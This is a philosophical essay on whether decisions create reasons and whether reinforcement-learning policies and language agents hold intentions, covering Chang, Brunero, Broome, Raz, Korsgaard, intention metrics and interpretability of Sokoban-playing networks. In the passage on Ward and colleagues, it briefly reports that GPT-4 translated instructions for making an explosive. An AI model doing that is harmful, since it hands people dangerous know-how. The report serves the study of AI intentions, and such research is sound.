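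The view is attractive partly because it explains some differences between people. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang points out that one rational person may have most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or go scuba diving. She thinks these differences express who the people are, and that psychological facts that merely happen to them don't explain this well.

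Chang places two limits on the power to create reasons. First, people can use it only when their "given" reasons, the ones they didn't create, have run out. This happens when the options are neither equal nor one better than the other, or when one is better but by no definite amount. It doesn't happen in exact ties, so a driver choosing between two equally good roads can't create a reason to take one of them. Second, if the given reasons favour one option, a created reason can never make the other option better. Suppose an oncologist is close to developing a cancer vaccine, and the anaesthetic for donating a kidney to Harry would dull the creativity she needs to finish it. She has most reason to keep her kidney, and committing herself to Harry can only narrow the margin by which keeping it is better.

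These limits rule out the usual bootstrapping cases. If the considerations for an act weigh 4 and those against it weigh 5, the given reasons have not run out, so a commitment adds nothing. If the difference has no definite size, a commitment can reduce it but not reverse it. Created reasons therefore don't behave like ordinary weights, which would tip the balance if they were heavy enough. Chang suggests that given facts form a fence and that the will is free only beyond it, but she only outlines the case for this view.

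Some of the remaining consequences are hard to accept. Chang says that a woman who has committed herself to a violent husband has less reason to leave him than a woman in the same position who hasn't, though both should leave. Her commitment may well make leaving harder, but it is difficult to see why it would weaken her reasons to leave. Chang also says that you could, "somewhat creepily", commit yourself to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room. If he needed a kidney and your given reasons had run out, you might have most reason to give him one of yours. Chang could reply that the given reasons against giving an organ to a stranger are decisive, but some people donate kidneys to strangers, and we don't usually think they're mistaken. Anyone who finds the Brad Pitt case absurd may suspect that your reason to help Harry comes from your history together rather than from your commitment.

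Chang can explain part of what goes wrong when Ana keeps changing courses. If Ana has committed herself to translation, she has most reason to stay, and the first transfer is a mistake. But Chang accepts that people can withdraw a commitment at will. Leaving a partner often does harm because the partner has come to rely on you, but nobody yet relies on Ana to translate anything. If she withdraws her commitment before each transfer and makes a new one, she follows her reasons every time and still loses £4,000.

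Chang could still criticise Ana in another way. Chang thinks that given reasons can't guide us in choosing what to will, but that we can use them to assess the activity of willing. We can therefore criticise Ana for making and unmaking commitments every week because it wastes money, which would be a reason not to behave like this even if nobody could create reasons.

### Whether decisions break ties

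T. M. Scanlon makes a narrower claim about ordinary decisions. Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* attributes to him the view that an intention can affect an agent's reasons only if she has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. On this view, Tom's decision to count the bricks in the town hall would create no reason to count them, since he had no good reason to do so before he decided. Ana's decision to become a translator could make a difference because she already had sufficient reason to become one.

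Brunero calls this the tie-breaker view and also attributes it to Chang, although she denies that intentions as such can create reasons. He argues that a version of the bootstrapping objection defeats both this view and the broader view that all intentions are reasons.

Ana's choice between the two careers shows why bootstrapping might be a problem even when options are tied. Before she decides, she may choose either course. Suppose that deciding on translation gives her conclusive reason to do it. Five minutes later, she ought not to choose physiotherapy, although she has learned nothing new, paid nothing and told nobody. If she idly changed her mind then, she would be acting against the balance of her reasons, which seems too harsh a verdict. Under Scanlon's restriction, she can't turn a bad option into a good one by deciding on it, but she can still turn an option she was free to refuse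 into one she ought to take.

A defender could reply that when she changes her mind, the reason disappears with the intention. But then the reason can't explain why she shouldn't change her mind, and we wanted it to explain that for someone who keeps paying to transfer.

In his 2007 paper, Brunero suggests that people accept the tie-breaker view because they confuse it with a similar view that causes no trouble. *Might Intentions Be Reasons?* (2009), a blog post on that paper, sets out Brunero's own view, which relies on intentions as evidence of what people will do. Ana has similar reasons to carry out a whole plan for becoming a translator and a whole plan for becoming a physiotherapist. Since she intends to translate, she can expect to complete only the first plan, so only the reason for that plan carries over to its steps.

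This explains why she should buy a dictionary and not the anatomy textbook. Her decision hasn't added anything to the case for translation, though it can seem to have broken the tie. White's objection that such predictions also strengthen the case for bad choices matters less here because neither career would be a bad choice.

The blog post goes further than Brunero and suggests that an intention can count in favour of a larger plan that includes it. Someone who intends to go to law school, and has begun the necessary steps, seems to have more reason than before to become a lawyer. This is plausible once he has passed some exams, because he has less left to do, but if he decided only this morning, he has as much left to do as he did yesterday.

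Brunero's account identifies what Ana wastes by transferring. She had a reason to complete either training, but none to pay for a place she would give up within a week. However, the account doesn't show how she could avoid the waste. When the second transfer comes up, she has already spent the first £2,000, and she can still intend to complete whichever course she chooses.

### Consistency without a new reason

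In the second half of his 2001 paper, Broome thinks that consistency can prevent a person from shifting arbitrarily between options with incommensurable values, even though her decision gives her no reason to keep to it. As long as Ana intends to train as a translator, rationality requires her to act on that intention. If she signed the transfer form while still intending to train as a translator, she would be irrational in the same way as someone who intends an end and refuses to take the means. But she can repudiate the intention without having a reason to.

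Broome's requirement describes ordinary persistence well. Most people who have chosen between two good careers carry on with the one they chose, without deciding every morning that it is better. They haven't repudiated the choice, so they act on it. But the requirement does little to hold people to their original choice. If Ana deliberately repudiates her intention and transfers, then a week later repudiates the new intention and transfers back, she satisfies the requirement throughout.

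To criticise her, we seem to need a standard that applies to a series of choices. Bratman's habits of reconsideration could provide one, since someone who reopened such questions only when she learned something new would have kept her £4,000. Another could be a rule against ending up with anything worse than an option one has already turned down. This would forbid even Ana's first transfer, because physiotherapy at a cost of £2,000 is worse than the free place she turned down at the start.

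Under this rule, Ana's earlier choices restrict what she may do next without making either career more valuable. Suppose another student on the translation course applied only for that course, so she never turned down a free place in physiotherapy. She could transfer to physiotherapy for £2,000 without breaking the rule, and she would get the same thing Ana would. A sceptic like Kolodny would ask why Ana should care about the place she turned down, now that she can't have it back. Ana could answer, as Bratman does in defending stable plans, that following the rule leaves her better off over time. But this doesn't show that transferring would be the worse choice now.

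### What success in a project adds

Suppose Ana, a translator, has translated nine of a poet's ten books. She would probably gain more from translating the tenth than a translator who had never taken an interest in the poet. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that a person's well-being depends largely on her success in worthwhile goals that she has willingly made her own. On this view, success with the tenth book counts for more in Ana's life because she has made translating the poet's work one of her goals.

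Raz doesn't think devotion can make up for a worthless goal. In his view, someone who spends all his time gambling, and does it well, has a less successful life than a farmer busy looking after his livestock. Simon Keller disagrees about the benefits of success. In *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* (2004), he argues that achieving any goal, even a foolish or immoral one, makes a person better off in one respect, and that the benefit grows with the productive effort she puts into it.

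John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in places like park squares. Suppose he sets out to count a lawn with 100,000 blades. The two views have roughly these implications:

| Case | What is missing | Benefit from success, on Raz's view | Benefit from success, on Keller's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana finishes the tenth book | Nothing | Large | Large |
| Ana decides to translate it, but a colleague does it first | Her effort | Little or none | Little or none |
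| A prisoner translates it under threat | A goal of his own | Little | Little |
| The man finishes counting the lawn | A worthwhile goal | Little or none | Fairly large |

The case of the colleague suggests that an intention adds little value without effort. White imagines deciding to turn each square tile in his bathroom by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking the same. He denies that his decision would give him any reason to do it. Keller could agree and say that White would benefit only from having done the work.

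Effort also needs an intention behind it to count as an achievement. Someone who counted every blade of grass on a lawn in his sleep would not have achieved a goal. So if achievement is valuable, an intention is part of what makes it possible.

If completing any goal adds the same amount to a person's well-being, that gain doesn't favour one goal over another when she is choosing between them. Suppose that completing a year's work on any goal adds 3, and that translating a poet is worth another 10 while counting blades of grass is worth nothing else. The totals are 13 and 3, but the 3 doesn't affect the comparison because she would get it either way.

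The commitment can make a difference later. When the man has a month of counting left, he can get the value of 3 for a month's work, while any new goal would take a year. He should stop counting if he could spend that month at a hospice doing something worth 4, but finish if the best alternative is worth only 2.

This resembles the case of the firm with the half-finished product, but another firm that acquired the product would have the same reason to finish it. Another man who took over the count at 90,000 could finish the lawn, but he wouldn't achieve what the first man would by counting all of it. The first man's past work therefore reduces the work remaining and also affects what finishing would mean for him. If Keller is right, the man really has made an option more valuable by pursuing it. But the added value depends on having done the work, so Ana's decision on Wednesday couldn't have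 added it to her visit by Thursday.

Keller's claim about the grass is harder to assess. Rawls's man enjoys counting and would presumably be upset if he had to stop, so he has reasons to finish that don't depend on the value of achievement. If he no longer enjoyed it and didn't mind whether he finished, it would be hard to see how counting the last 10,000 blades would do him any good. If Ana had similarly lost interest in the poet, finishing the tenth book would still seem to complete something worthwhile. This comparison supports Raz and suggests that how much the pursuit of a goal can add depends greatly on the goal's worth.

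### Korsgaard's argument

Raz takes it for granted that some goals are worthwhile before anyone adopts them. Christine Korsgaard thinks that goals get their value from rational choice. She develops the argument from Kant, in work that includes *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), and it runs roughly as follows when applied to Ana:

1. When Ana rationally chooses to visit her friend, she treats the visit as good.
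2. The visit isn't good whatever else is true. Its goodness depends on something, such as Ana's interest in it.
3. Her wanting to go isn't enough to make it good, because people want things that aren't worth having. She also has to choose it rationally.
4. So, in choosing the visit, she treats her own rational choice as what makes it good.
5. Her choice can make things good only if her capacity for rational choice has a value that doesn't depend on anything further.
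6. So she must treat this capacity as valuable in itself, and what she rationally chooses really is good.

Someone like Raz would reject the third step. He could agree that the visit isn't good in every circumstance, but say that it is good here because Ana's friend has had a bad month and enjoys her company. Her choice would then respond to this value rather than create it. The fifth step is also doubtful, because things can give others a status they don't have themselves, as when an unmarried registrar marries a couple.

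The main objection is to the last step, from how Ana treats the visit to how good it is. A man who bets his savings on red may have to treat red as a good bet, but that doesn't make it one. Even if people can't choose rationally without regarding their choices as a source of value, they might be mistaken to regard them that way.

Korsgaard can reply that we have no independent standard of goodness that Ana might fail to meet. On her view, what makes something good is that a rational agent must treat it as good when deciding what to do. Her reply therefore depends heavily on which choices count as rational. G. A. Cohen objected that a member of the Mafia could treat shooting a rival in the kneecaps as what he has most reason to do. Korsgaard answers that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity in others as well as in himself, so the Mafioso has not thought through what his own agency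 commits him to. Chang doubts that any argument of this kind succeeds. She can say that the Mafioso's given reasons not to shoot are decisive, though she accepts that he may create some reason to shoot.

She also asks why anyone should follow the rules that supposedly make a person a rational agent. Certain norms may be part of being a torturer, but we can still ask what reason a torturer has to follow them. If the answer is another rule of rational agency, we can ask the same question about that rule. If the answer is that following the rules is worthwhile in some other way, then choice isn't the source of all value. Korsgaard's supporters would say that nobody can stop being an agent the way a torturer can quit his job, but being unable to avoid a rule is not obviously the same as having a reason to follow it.

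Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument doesn't show that Ana's choice makes the visit better than the concert. It doesn't establish how much value a choice confers, so it gives us no reason to think that the visit's value has risen from 7 to more than 8. And if Ana reconsidered on Thursday and rationally chose the concert, the concert would have the value that comes from being chosen, whatever she had decided on Wednesday.

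## Whether a learned policy without a planner can have intentions

An agent built to the 1988 design keeps its intentions in a store that a programmer can read. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is easy to find out what such agents intend because the code records it. A system trained by trial and error has no such store, but it may still head steadily for a goal over hundreds of steps, and anyone watching will be tempted to say that it has decided where to go.

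### Learning what to do from reward

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves along a corridor ten steps long, with goal A at the left end (position 0) and goal B at the right end (position 10). Reaching either goal earns 10 points and ends the run. Each step subtracts 1 point. The agent observes its position and can step left or right.

In Q-learning, the agent stores an estimate for every combination of position and action, starting at 0. After each step, it adjusts the estimate for that step towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action at the new position. Suppose it wanders to position 1 and steps left to A. The reward is 9, which is 10 for the goal minus 1 for the step. If each adjustment closes half the gap, the estimate rises to 4.5 the first time and 6.75 the second, and gradually approaches 9. The estimate for stepping left from position 2 then rises towards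 8, which is the 9 available from position 1 minus 1 for the step.

After enough runs, the estimates at position 3 are about 7 for stepping left and 5 for stepping right, so the agent steps left. It doesn't work out a route to A, because training has already summed up the consequences of each step in a single number. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, and some learn the policy directly. (A network might carry out a search internally, but we could only find that out by examining it.)

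Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, compare agents that follow policies with agents that form intentions and plan how to achieve them. They call a complete policy a universal plan because, unlike a fixed list of actions, it has an action ready for every state. In their example, the second action on the list misfires, and the third would then take the agent back to where it started. The drawback of a policy is the amount of computation needed to find it. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, they also tested both kinds of agent in Tileworld. The policy-based agent did better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large to solve exactly.

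### What "value" means in reinforcement learning

A value function estimates the total future reward from a situation under a given policy. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward from the first step, $r_2$ from the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means an average over everything that might happen if the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, 10 points from the third step count as 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. In the corridor $\gamma$ is 1, so rewards count in full whenever they come.

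Value in this sense is a forecast of reward, and it doesn't measure commitment. At position 6, the best policy goes to B and has a value of 6. A policy of always walking left sticks to A whatever happens, but it has a value of only 4 at that position because it goes all the way to A.

A high value also does not show that an outcome is good. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recommends videos and receives a reward of 1 whenever the user watches. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, so a policy of matching their taste and a policy of showing addictive videos both have a value of 1, although the second may be much worse for the user.

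### Pushing the agent back

Suppose the agent starts at position 5, where the two goals are equally attractive, and a random tie-break sends it left. It takes two steps towards A, and something then pushes it three steps back, to position 6. Reaching A would now take 6 steps and net 4 points, while reaching B would take 4 steps and net 6. The agent can't recover the 2 points it lost on its first two steps, whichever goal it chooses.

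After the push, an optimal policy that sees only the agent's position goes to B. An agent that holds to its choice goes to A and ends up 2 points worse off, much as most of Cheng's players went back to the restaurant they had first chosen. The two agents behave identically until the push, even though the first has not settled on a goal. It keeps walking left because the tie-break has taken it to position 4, where A is closer.

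Going to A after the push doesn't prove commitment either, since an agent that always walks left would do the same. To tell a committed agent from one that always walks left, we have to keep the position fixed and vary what happened before, just as we compared Ana with a woman in the same circumstances who had not made up her mind.

| Agent now at position 6 | If it had been heading for A | If it had been heading for B |
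|---|---|---|
| Follows the optimal policy for its position | Goes to B | Goes to B |
| Always walks left | Goes to A | Goes to A |
| Holds to its choice | Goes to A | Goes to B |

Only the third agent's behaviour depends on what it chose earlier. A policy that depends only on the present state must give the same action, or the same action probabilities, after any two histories that end in the same state. It can therefore stick to an earlier decision only if the state records that decision.

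A simple record would be a note in the agent's memory of which goal it chose. The policy then chooses each move using both the position and the note, so it can go left from position 6 with one note and right with the other. The record could also be a piece of text, or activity in a neural network that carries over from one step to the next.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes language agents, each of which is a large language model inside a program that stores its observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each day, the language model writes a plan for each inhabitant and the program saves it. The plan then guides what that inhabitant does, though events can lead to revisions. The model need not change from one day to the next, because the decision is stored in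 the text it receives.

But the record has to work as a record of a decision. If the agent is still facing A after the push, and turning round reduces its payoff by 3, going to B nets only 3 while going to A still nets 4, so A is better on payoff alone. The agent's earlier choice left it facing A, as Ana's decision left her with a train ticket, but the direction it faces is not working as a record of that choice.

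### When training rewards persistence

Suppose designers discourage a robot from dithering between two goals by adding 3 points whenever it finishes at the first goal it approached. After the push, A nets 7 points and B nets 6, so an agent that can remember which goal it approached first learns to go back to A. It behaves like the third agent in the table, but only because going back earns the most reward.

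This means that we can't infer an intention from persistence alone, and need to know what other effects the record of the earlier choice has. The agent could still have an intention. Evolution and upbringing may have rewarded persistence in people too, and Bratman defends our habits of persistence by their results.

Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, lists some of the jobs that people expect intentions to do. Besides the ones that Bratman describes, these include directing the agent's attention to what is relevant and helping it monitor its progress. Bridewell suggests using lists like this to test artificial systems, though he doesn't claim that his own is complete. In the corridor, an experimenter could use four tests:

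1. **Dependence on an earlier choice.** Two copies of the agent stand at position 6 in identical surroundings. One had chosen A and the other B, and they go different ways.
2. **Exclusion of conflicting options.** Two boxes at position 6 each contain a point. Opening the red one closes off A, and opening the blue one closes off B. The copy heading for A opens the blue box and leaves the red one alone, even if the red one contains 2 points.
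3. **Search for means.** The door to A is locked and the key is in a side room. The copy heading for A looks for the key, while the copy heading for B doesn't bother.
4. **Selective reconsideration.** The agent ignores a rise in B's prize from 10 to 11 but responds to a rise to 100, and it gives up on A if A disappears.

A very simple program can pass the first and fourth tests, though few people would say it has much of an intention. It needs only to store one item in memory and switch goals when the other goal is better by more than 5 points.

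Passing the second test shows that the agent left the red box shut, but not whether it considered the contents first. The same difficulty arose with the players in the restaurant game. The third test is hard to interpret because a policy trained on thousands of locked doors may fetch the key as a learned response, without searching for a solution. Bridewell's example is a robot that meets a door it can't open and has to acquire a skill, build a tool or ask for help. A fair test of search would need an obstacle the training didn't cover.

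A system that passes only the first and fourth tests has kept a decision, but an intention also guides further planning. A system that never works out how to do anything has no planning for its decision to guide. If training has produced a process that looks for means to whatever goal is on record, sets aside conflicting options and stops when the record changes, that process fills the role Bratman gives to planning, even without a separate module labelled "planner". Whether a particular network contains such a process is an empirical question.

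### Aiming at an outcome and being committed to it

Simari and Parsons define an intention as a state that an agent has committed to bringing about, and they show how to translate between intentions and policies.

The half of the translation that extracts an intention from a policy follows the policy from the agent's present state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until it reaches a state that is better than its neighbours. That state counts as the intention. For the optimal corridor agent at position 3, this gives an intention to reach A. After the push, it gives an intention to reach B, although the agent has no earlier decision to reconsider. This procedure shows where the policy leads, which isn't the same as what the agent is committed to.

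Translating in the other direction, from a plan to a policy, does preserve a commitment. Suppose a planning agent at position 5 intends to walk to A. Simari and Parsons assign rising numbers, from 1 to 5, to the steps of its plan and 0 to everything else. A standard algorithm then fills in the remaining positions. The resulting policy goes straight back to A after the push, because B no longer offers any reward. The commitment lies in the choice of which plan to translate. Simari and Parsons call the result a "snapshot" that may no longer be valid if the planning agent changes its intention.

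A single policy can cover all the agent's intentions if it is built by working out which intention the agent would adopt in each state. But suppose the agent has already chosen A and reaches position 6, where it would adopt B if it deliberated afresh. The policy sends it to B, so the commitment to A is lost unless each state includes a record of what the agent has chosen.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues want to know whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian was acting towards that outcome. They compare its policy with the policies most and least likely to cause the collision. If $P_\pi$ is the probability of the collision under the car's own policy, and $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under consideration could achieve, the intention quotient is

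$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

The denominator measures how much influence the car had, which they call its scope of agency. If the road was so icy that nothing the car did would have mattered much, the quotient is weak evidence. In their simulated accident, one car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so they varied the scenario, for example by making the road less slippery or removing a truck that blocked the view. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.86 and the scope of agency 0.52, which passed their thresholds for evidence of intentional behaviour. A second car's quotient averaged 0.53, which was inconclusive. A third car's averaged 0.14, which they count as evidence that it didn't intend the collision.

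They suggest that the quotient could also measure how committed an agent is to an outcome, but note that they don't model reconsideration over time. This matters because the quotient measures how effectively a policy brings about an outcome, whatever the reason. At position 6 in the corridor, an agent that always walks left has a quotient of 1 for reaching A, and so does an agent that is sticking to its choice of A.

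The quotient can also be high for a side effect. Suppose a car's designers rewarded it only for arriving quickly, and the fastest way to drive has an 80 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, when the possible range is 10 to 90 per cent. The quotient is then (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.88, even though hitting the pedestrian doesn't help the car arrive sooner. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept that a policy alone gives incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it doesn't show what the agent believes.

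Ward and colleagues offer a definition that handles side effects better. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. The speeding car likewise doesn't intend the collision, since a guaranteed collision would not make driving slowly any better for it.

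The full definition covers people who act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and she would keep the money if she could achieve only one of these. Under the definition, she intends the outcomes in the smallest set that, if guaranteed together, would make not giving just as good for her. Receiving the charity's newsletter isn't in that set, so she doesn't intend it.

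Another version of the test uses behaviour alone. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Ward and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive, which it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user about explosives. Presumably the added sentence made the request look more suspicious as well as guaranteeing the outcome.

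At position 3 in the corridor, the optimal agent nets 7 by walking to A. If it were certain to get A's 10 points anyway, it could stand still and have all 10, so it intends to reach A. After the push, it intends to reach B for the same reason. It therefore has an intention at every step without ever being committed to one. This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' definition, which they state is distinct from intentions for the future. The definition captures what an agent is aiming at now. Under it, the agent that goes back to A would also intend to get there, compared with standing still, but the definition wouldn't explain why that agent passed up the better option at B.

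### Whether sampling can be choosing

Even a system that passed all four tests would not convince everyone. Philosophers who favour an interpretive view think a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational is a good way to predict and explain what it does. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Bridewell observes that when the Go champion Lee Se-dol played the program AlphaGo, he had to predict its moves by asking what a rational opponent trying to win would do, and details of the code would not have helped him. Functionalists ask instead whether the system has an internal state with the right causes and effects. The four tests fit that approach, since they check what the record of a choice does.

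In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) rejects both approaches as grounds for holding language models morally responsible. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet denies that this variation amounts to choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the answer's author.

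He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. He thinks language models lack both, since their words, like the reading on a thermometer, have meaning only for the people who read them. He applies this to models that write out their reasoning too. They may generate several solutions and pick the most consistent one, but in his view they don't recognise any of them as supported by reasons.

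Keshet is right that a random selection isn't automatically a decision, but people sometimes decide by tossing a coin and can still be settled afterwards. Whether they have decided depends on whether the result shapes what they do later. Suppose a model writes "I will take the morning train." If nothing it does later depends on that sentence, it hasn't committed itself to anything. But if the sentence is saved to a file and leads the model to rule out a breakfast meeting and search for tickets, the sentence has some of the effects of a commitment, however the program picked the words.

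His argument doesn't depend on random sampling. He notes that a program can always pick the most probable word, which removes the variation, and he would presumably deny that the model is then choosing. He describes training mainly as learning to predict human text, but many language models are later trained with reinforcement learning, in which they produce their own outputs and receive rewards for them. This may make their behaviour more goal-directed, though he could say that it still doesn't make their words mean anything to them.

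The dispute is therefore about whether intention requires states that are meaningful to their owner. Keshet replies to functionalists that no amount of behaviour can settle this, because the right pattern of inputs and outputs doesn't establish such meaning. Some functionalists would answer that the system's internal organisation also matters, and would ask what is missing once that is right too.

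His conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which seems to require more than intention does. A cat that stalks a bird isn't to blame for killing it, yet many people would say the cat intends to catch it. Keshet could agree if he thinks the cat's states mean something to the cat. So a language agent could keep its decisions and plan around them without being a proper target for blame, whether or not we call those states intentions.

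In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend judging each capacity separately. In their view, a system's abilities can make it reasonable to describe it "as if" it had goals or memory, without settling whether it really has intentions, understanding or consciousness. They warn that fluent language makes people see a mind where the evidence for one is weak. This is a good reason to test what a stored plan does before relying on how naturally the system talks about it.

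### Whether anything can be good for such a system

If the corridor agent goes to A and nets 4 instead of 6, it has done worse by the designers' scoring. It is much less obvious that it has done worse for itself, because an option can be better or worse for a system only if things can go well or badly for that system.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents can have intentions. In Smallville, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other inhabitants, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. On a widely held view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent seems to meet this condition, so it seems to desire a successful party. One leading theory of well-being holds that satisfying one's desires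 makes one's life go better. If that theory is right, the party's success would be good for the agent.

They argue that this doesn't require the agent to be conscious. They suggest that if we met intelligent aliens, we could know they had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they had experiences. They don't claim to have proved that any AI system has well-being, but they think the uncertainty should change how we treat such systems.

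One could resist the argument by denying that the agent has desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a hedonic theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. On this theory, if the agent can't feel anything, it doesn't desire the party, even if it works hard on the invitations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone could be moved by duty and take no pleasure in it. This is a good objection to the hedonic theory, but it doesn't show that satisfying a desire benefits a being that feels nothing, because a person who acts from duty without pleasure still has other experiences.

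Keshet's argument suggests a different reply. The sentence that gives the agent its goal has meaning for the researchers who wrote it but, on his view, none for the agent. The sentence would then not be a desire, just as a thermostat's setting is not a desire for warmth.

The disposition-based view may also attribute beliefs and desires too widely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some versions of it, even a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs. If it also counts as having desires, then reaching a goal might be good for the agent in the corridor. Someone who finds that absurd could limit well-being to systems whose behaviour we can't explain better in simpler terms, which is how Dennett and others avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers. We can explain the corridor agent's behaviour completely by its table of numbers, but it is much harder to explain the behaviour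 of a language agent organising a party without mentioning the party.

Suppose they are right about the party. The agent's initial description included the goal, and the daily plans came later. A successful party would then be good for the agent because the agent desires it, and it would be just as good if the agent had never made a plan and another inhabitant had organised everything. An intention the agent recorded on Monday would help bring the party about, but recording it would not make the party any better for the agent.

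## What has been found inside trained networks and language-model agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes round a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play by trial and error, without giving it a model of how the game works or a procedure for searching through possible moves.

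After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. On harder levels, it did about 5 per cent better when the researchers made it stand still for a few moves at the start. The board doesn't change during the pause, so the pause should not help a network that had only learned a response to each board.

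Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour, and they count benefiting from extra time as one sign of it. This definition doesn't specify what the network does during that time. The network could store a plan in the internal activity it carries over from one move to the next.

### Reading and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and examined its internal activity with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a weighted sum of that activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

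Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for one square. The probes still did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network must have computed much of the information about future moves.

When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one example, it began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the arrows became steadily better at predicting its later actions.

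But a pattern can predict what an agent will do without influencing it. To test for influence, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent takes without intervention, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for its first step. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar strength.

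| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples, adding the patterns changed the arrows for the rest of the route as well. This counts against the rival explanation that the patterns merely pushed the agent in a new direction and it improvised from there. The network also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage of training when the probes could read its plans reliably.

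Bush and colleagues also tested the network on kinds of boards that training didn't cover. It formed plans when there were extra boxes and when walls appeared or vanished during play. This is good evidence that trial and error can produce a planner that nobody designed.

### Whether the Sokoban network keeps to its plan

An agent may plan without being committed to anything. Like the optimal agent in the corridor, the network might follow whichever route looks best at each move. The experiments with long routes can't rule this out, because the researchers re-added the "never" patterns at every step. If they had altered the plan only once, and the agent had kept to the long route while the short one was still open, that would have been evidence of commitment.

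More directly relevant to the question is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of this design. They found that parts of its memory, which they call path channels, store the moves it is going to make. Some channels hold moves for the near future, while others hold moves that must wait until another box has passed through the same square.

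They then erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves, so that the network had to work out their contents again from the board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5 per cent. This difference wasn't due only to the number of channels erased, since erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

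So the network relies on plans it made earlier. Commitment could explain this, but the best alternative explanation is that storing a plan saves work. Someone doing a long sum relies on the intermediate results she has written down, but she'll cross one out as soon as she sees it is wrong.

The path channels also compete. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active in the network at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

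This looks like filtering, since the losing route drops out. Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the activity in these channels to a value function, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. On that reading, suppressing a route is more like re-evaluating it. (The comparison is loose. The activity doesn't reflect how long a route is, and the network favours short routes only because they join up sooner.)

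I don't think it shows either filtering or re-evaluation, because the suppression is part of how the network chooses, and those effects of an intention come after the choice.

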